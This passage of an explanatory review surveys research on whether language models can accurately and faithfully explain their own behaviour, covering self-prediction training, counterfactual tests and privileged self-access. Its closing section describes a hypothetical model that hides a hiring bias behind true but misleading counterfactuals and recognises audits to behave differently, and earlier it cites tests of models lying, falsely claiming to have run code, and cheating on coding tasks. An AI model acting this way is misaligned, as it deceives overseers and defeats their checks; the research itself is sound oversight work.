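Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on claims about themselves. Opus had investigated one of them, Qwen 3 8B, and the other, Qwen 3.5 397B, had investigated itself. Each model saw its own response in a conversation and answered "yes" or "no" to a claim about what an edit would do. Separately, the researchers trained both models to write open-ended reports explaining their own behavior, using the investigators' reports as examples.

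The researchers tested both kinds of training on hints, which the training had not targeted. In half the cases, the hint had changed the model's answer, and in the other half, the model would have given the same answer without it. The yes/no version asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. The open-ended version asked why the model had answered as it did, and a judge checked whether the reply cited the hint as the reason. The percentages of correct replies below are calculated from the reported hit and false-alarm rates.

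| Model | Type of hint | Yes/no, before → after | Open-ended, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | User's moral opinion | 50 → 87 | 50 → 51 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Cue in an exam question | 50 → 65 | 54 → 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | User's moral opinion | 50 → 56 | 50 → 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Cue in an exam question | 59 → 72 | 68 → 71 |

Training on yes/no claims helped in all four cases. The small model did better than Opus 4.8 on moral opinions (87 percent against 78) but worse on exam cues (65 against 83). The large model's scores are lower because it rarely answers "yes". On moral opinions, it identified only 11 percent of the hints that had mattered, but it gave no false positives.

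Open-ended training made the small model mention hints more often but did not teach it to identify which ones had affected its answers. Before training, its explanations almost never attributed an answer to the user's opinion. Afterward, they did so in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and 82 percent of those where it had not. The large model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent.

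The difference was clearer on new claims from the investigations. Both models trained on yes/no claims came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, including on conversations from an automated testing tool that the training data had not covered. Karvonen and colleagues gave the open-ended reports to the same five observers that the untrained models' explanations had not helped. The trained models' reports helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the reports confidently described specific edits but were often wrong about their effects.

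Part of the reason may be that the answers to yes/no claims are more trustworthy training data than the investigator's reports. An experiment supplies the answer to each claim, but no comparable test shows that a whole report is right. The reports also quote results such as "about 83% of the time", so a model trained to imitate them may learn to state precise results for experiments that nobody has run.

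The tests may also understate what the models learned. Strong observers already predict well from the conversation, so an explanation has to be very good to help them. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviour with a single clear trigger, every model trained on reports became more likely to name that trigger. They treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training examples and the test.

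This experiment compares two kinds of training, each tested in its own format. It does not show whether a model trained only on yes/no claims would write better prose.

### From verified questions to ordinary answers

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closer to testing that kind of transfer. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6 27B a separate role, alongside the user and the assistant, for answering questions about the assistant. They first used supervised training on questions about what the assistant would do or had done. They then added reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions and on claims in the style of CHIVE. For each claim, the model gave a probability $p$ that a behaviour would occur after an edit, and was penalised by the squared error $(p - q)^2$, where $q$ was the measured frequency.

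Five tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, falsely claiming to have run code, and cheating on programming tasks. The new role reached an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the untrained assistant directly. The CHIVE-style claims probably contributed little, because supervised training alone had reached 0.904. They helped more when the model reasoned before answering. In that setting, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.719 to 0.823, which was still below the score without reasoning.

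The assistant also became better at answering follow-up questions about itself, with its AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892, even though the researchers had trained only the other role to answer them. The ability to self-report may have carried over from that role to the assistant. The assistant's behaviour had also changed, which might have made it easier to judge. But an outside model that read only the conversations improved much less, from 0.828 to 0.848, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

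These were all choices between two answers. The researchers did not check whether free-form replies were accurate, so the assistant may have become better at saying whether it had lied without becoming better at explaining why.

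## What a passed test shows about the model's reasoning

Suppose the heart model passes its test. Its counterfactual stated that it would predict a low risk for the same patient at a blood pressure of 110, and in a fresh context it does. The clinician may now conclude that his blood pressure led to the original prediction. Spelled out, her argument is:

1. The explanation states what the model would do with a certain input.
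2. The model does it.
3. Therefore, the explanation reports what produced the original answer.

She can observe that both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. It is about what happened between input and output, which the premises don't cover. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties that the argument treats as one. A self-report is accurate if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. (They call accurate reports "faithful", a weaker use of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's.) Running the model again tests only accuracy.

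### What a true counterfactual leaves open

If only the blood pressure changed, and the answer reliably changed with it, blood pressure made a difference to this model's answer for this patient. This is a causal finding, and the clinician can make it without knowing how the network works. But it doesn't show how the model reached its answer or identify the other causes. For example, the answer may also depend on the patient being at least 55.

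Imagine two programs that classify patients. One predicts a high risk if the blood pressure is at least 120. The other looks up each patient in a long table that contains the same answers. Every counterfactual that is true of one program is true of the other, so even testing every possible patient could not distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter to a clinician who only wants to know what the program would answer, but it matters to an engineer who wants to correct one wrong answer, because moving the threshold affects many patients while changing a table entry affects only one.

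Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a difference inside real networks. They trained Qwen 3 32B to choose products for 100 invented characters with random hidden preferences. One was Gregor Samsa, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other attributes. The training examples contained only choices. In a separate session, the model had to state how much weight each attribute carried. It learned to make the choices before it could accurately report the weights it used. Early in training, its choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated hardly matched the ones it used (0.25). Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

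The researchers then built 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 (1 would mean identical patterns), compared with 0.08 in the others. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

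The clinician needs this kind of evidence to support the conclusion, because it suggests that the decision and the report draw on the same information. But all the accurate models were extensions of the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones were extensions of the earlier version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the two versions. The experiment also had no models whose reports were accurate but ungrounded, which is the possibility the clinician has to rule out.

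Guo and colleagues intervened more directly, by copying the model's internal activity from one exam question to another. Both questions in each pair had the same hint, but it had changed the model's answer to only one of them. The places in the network where copying shifted the answer were largely the places where it shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is unsurprising, since the model has to read the same question to answer it and to explain the answer. A version trained without the penalty on changed behaviour still reached 0.53, even though its explanations fitted the old model better than they fitted the version itself. The difference between 0.89 and 0.53 is therefore better evidence of a link between answer and explanation than 0.89 alone.

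### Passing by imitating people

Madsen and colleagues pointed out that a model can also pass the test by imitating people, without any knowledge of itself. Almost anyone could rewrite a negative film review so that a language model would call it positive, without having used that model.

Atkinson and colleagues may have observed this kind of success. Before they trained any preferences into the Qwen models, all but the smallest described their choices better than chance, and the larger ones were more accurate. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both tasks. A model might choose a cheap, quiet washing machine for Gregor because most people would want one, and report that preference for the same reason. When training replaced these common-sense preferences with random ones, models of every size learned to choose accordingly, but only the largest began to regain its earlier accuracy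 in describing its choices. The stated preferences of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

A counterfactual that a model produces by imitating human explanations can still be true. But its success is weak evidence that the next one will be true, because imitation fails where the model departs from human judgement, and those are the cases in which people most need an explanation. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the behaviour is odd. Few people would expect a model's answer about a piece of code to depend on whether the code's inputs are named "max" and "min", so a model that correctly predicted this about itself would probably not be imitating a human explanation.

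*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related problem in people. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Whether a model knows more than an observer

Imitation would be less of a worry if models used privileged access to describe themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual test for this in *Looking Inward*, which compares how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own short answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, so if only the examples mattered, it should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did.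 But on new tasks, Llama was right 48.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 31.8 percent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4 percent accuracy against 36.6 percent. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped after the first 10,000.

Later studies disagree about how far this advantage extends. The percentages in the table measure different things from row to row, so they are comparable only within a row.

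| Study | Task | The model itself | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict whether Llama 70B will give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Predict what Qwen 3 8B would answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Explain a GPT-5 model's answer so that observers can predict others (normalized gain) | 35.9% | 31.7% |
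| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | The same for a Gemma 3 model | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit changes behaviour found in ordinary use | No better than the other model | – |

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and compared how much the two explanations helped observers. They did not train any models for this comparison. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Some models could reread the reasoning they had written before answering, which may account for part of the advantage. The Gemma 3 models had no such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest.

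The borrowed explanations were still 88 to 95 percent as useful as the originals, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote them. The remaining advantage could also arise without access to the earlier computation. Two models can agree that a patient is at high risk while one gives more weight to his age and the other to his cholesterol. Each will tend to mention the factor it gives more weight to, so its explanation will fit its own later answers better. A doctor with settled opinions could likewise give explanations that fit her later diagnoses without remembering how she reached a particular one.

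The contrast between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Karvonen and colleagues is harder to explain, because both trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of changes to a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. Neither model did better on claims about itself than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage on hints. They also suggest that both models must first learn the target's general habits, which takes longer when the behaviour is varied, so an advantage might appear only with more training.

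A result from Li and colleagues fits the second suggestion poorly. When they trained models to describe internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama's advantage over Qwen was greatest with few training examples. However, that was a different task, and the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

The length of the behaviour may also matter. Binder and colleagues propose that a model predicts itself by simulation. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then take the "u". This would explain why the models they tested couldn't predict the tone of their own film reviews, since a whole review is too long to simulate in one step. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen had to work out only one letter, the answer it would give to an exam question without the hint. The claims of Karvonen and colleagues often concern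 whole responses and how frequently something happens in them, so simulation would help much less. However, length doesn't obviously explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints.

Even a clear advantage would not establish that a model observes its own reasoning, because a model can learn what it would say by simulating its answer, without learning why. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and does not treat it as proof that the model is aware of its own processing. The paper mentions an earlier test in which models did barely better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well.

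The access may not be exclusive to the model. Li and colleagues found that the older Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as that model did, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, so similar internal activity seems to matter more than being the same model. In some tasks, models show no sign of an advantage in judging themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes asking models to judge the temperature, or randomness, at which a sentence was written, and comparing their judgements of themselves with those of other models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models.

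Whether a claim comes from the heart model or an outsider matters when the clinician has to rely on it without being able to check it. If she has already checked the claim, a correct prediction is equally useful from either source.

### Three assumptions about reasoning

The tests of faithfulness that researchers were using by 2020 relied on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified but did not necessarily endorse. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that none of the three holds for language models that explain themselves.

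| Assumption | What it means | Objection | Do repeated runs answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Models that reason alike predict alike, and the reverse | One model can give different answers to the same input | They measure the variation, but do not reveal the reasoning |
| Prediction assumption | A model's decisions on similar inputs are alike exactly when its reasoning is | A change as small as a missing comma can change the answer | Only if the runs also vary the wording |
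| Linearity assumption | Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | The model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training | No, this needs different inputs |

The clinician's conclusion depends on the reverse half of the model assumption, that the same answers imply the same reasoning. The threshold program and the table program are a counterexample, because they give the same answers by different methods. Random variation is not the cause, since even if both programs gave random answers with the same probabilities, a million runs would not tell them apart.

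Repeated runs answer the objection when the claim is only about how often something happens, but it takes many of them. If the model predicts a low risk in 18 of 30 runs at a blood pressure of 110, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42 to 75 percent. The explanation also varies from run to run, so testing one sampled explanation reveals little about the others the model might have given.

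Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, testing a counterfactual requires several wordings of the same case. If the model rates the edited patient "low risk" in one wording and "high risk" in most others, the counterfactual depended on the wording and doesn't show how the model generally rates that patient. Running the original wording more times would only make the clinician more confident in the mistaken "low risk" result.

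Outside knowledge is less of a problem for the tests than Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest. Suppose a model recognises a film from a review and remembers that critics hated it. It names "boring" as the decisive word, but still calls the review negative after someone blanks out that word. The explanation rightly fails the test, because the word was not decisive. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

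The independence assumption is a more serious problem for scores that give each word a separate share of the credit, as the review with "wonderful" and "brilliant" showed. A counterfactual avoids this problem because testing it means running the model on the whole changed text. It needs the three assumptions only when someone treats it as a description of the model's reasoning, rather than as a claim about one input.

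A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that, under the prediction assumption, a single suitable case can disprove a method's faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue, more generally, that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues show that this claim is too broad, at least for models trained on narrow tasks.

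### Usefulness for action

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make and act on better-informed decisions. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers could then compare the accuracy and workload of doctors with and without the explanations. The paper presents actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

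Jacovi and Goldberg had already described how such a measure could mislead. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect what the system used. The explanations are useful because they signal whether the answer is correct.

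The proposal makes most sense when the explanation is an argument about the patient. A doctor can check whether high blood pressure supports a diagnosis without knowing whether it influenced the model. But to predict whether the model will repeat a mistake with another patient, she needs a claim about the model, and better decisions in the past do not show that the claim is true.

### Why ask the model at all?

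If a claim is checkable, the clinician could skip the explanation and run the model at 110. Binder and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both concede that predicting such results has no direct use, since anyone with access to the model can obtain them.

A model that suggests an edit saves the tester part of the search for what to run. The suggestion doesn't have to be reliable, because the tester will check it. But this is no particular reason to ask the model being tested. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a tool that reads a model's internal activity to find out why it misbehaved, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An outside source of ideas may be just as good, although the model's own explanation is often already there and takes no extra work to get.

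Karvonen and colleagues also argue that checkable cases are a proxy for cases nobody can check. In their example, a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test, without mentioning the suspicion. Deleting a sentence from the prompt may not establish whether it did. Anthropic has investigated such questions with tools that read its models' internal activity, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it hedges the results heavily because nobody knows the right answers. A method that proves reliable on similar, checkable questions might deserve more trust on these. They say the argument's main weakness is that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between checkable and uncheckable causes.

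Their own null result on privileged access gives less reason to assume that overlap. If a model predicts the effects of edits by learning its general habits, as an outsider can, this skill may not help it answer a question whose answer lies only in its internal state. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behavior also showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks that required them to coordinate with copies of themselves.

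Researchers can build a closer proxy by putting something into the network themselves, so that they know the right answer. In one experiment, models had to say whether someone had altered their internal activity by adding the pattern for a concept. Some Claude models detected some of the alterations and rarely reported one that had not happened. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept, but nobody altered its activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had detected the real alterations with few false alarms, yet they often reported an alteration in the new condition too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered activity from a manipulated prompt, so the models may have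 noticed only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in tests that ask models to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so success didn't require access to that activity. Even when researchers know the internal fact, a model's correct report of it may be based on something else, such as the input.

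Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on a proxy is a bad sign for the harder cases. This inference seems safer than trusting a method because it succeeded, but it isn't certain. The three tools that failed to help in their study had helped in earlier ones, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model and the quirk showed up as a concept absent from the prompt. A method can therefore fail to identify which part of a prompt mattered and still detect a concept that the prompt doesn't contain.

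### A model with a reason to misreport

Most of these experiments studied models with no obvious reason to hide anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its measure as an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. It also does not establish how explanations in harmless settings relate to those of a model that tries to obscure its reasoning.

A good average can easily conceal rare failures. A model that misreports in one case out of a thousand will pass 300 randomly chosen checks with a probability of

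$$(1 - 0.001)^{300} \approx 0.74$$

If it misreports only when the stakes are high, and the checks use ordinary cases, the chance of catching it is lower still.

A model can also conceal its reasoning without making a false claim. Suppose a hiring model favours graduates of one university and has learned to conceal this. It rejects an applicant from elsewhere and writes that it would have accepted her with two more years of experience. The counterfactual may well be true, because enough experience could outweigh the preference. If so, it will pass every time someone tests it, while directing attention away from the university.

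An auditor can do better by choosing the edits herself. If she asks whether a degree from the favoured university would have changed the decision, and the model answers "no", she can refute the answer by running the model on the edited CV. But she first has to suspect that the university matters. The model might also recognise the two nearly identical CVs as an audit and treat them alike, and then its decisions would not show how it treats real applicants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports rare signs that models recognised its evaluation.

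Li and colleagues warn that more accurate self-descriptions could encourage people to rely on them too much. In high-stakes cases, they want people to check these descriptions by running experiments on the model's behaviour or by examining its internal computations. Examining the computations is more promising for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, because researchers don't have to assume that its behaviour in the test is typical.
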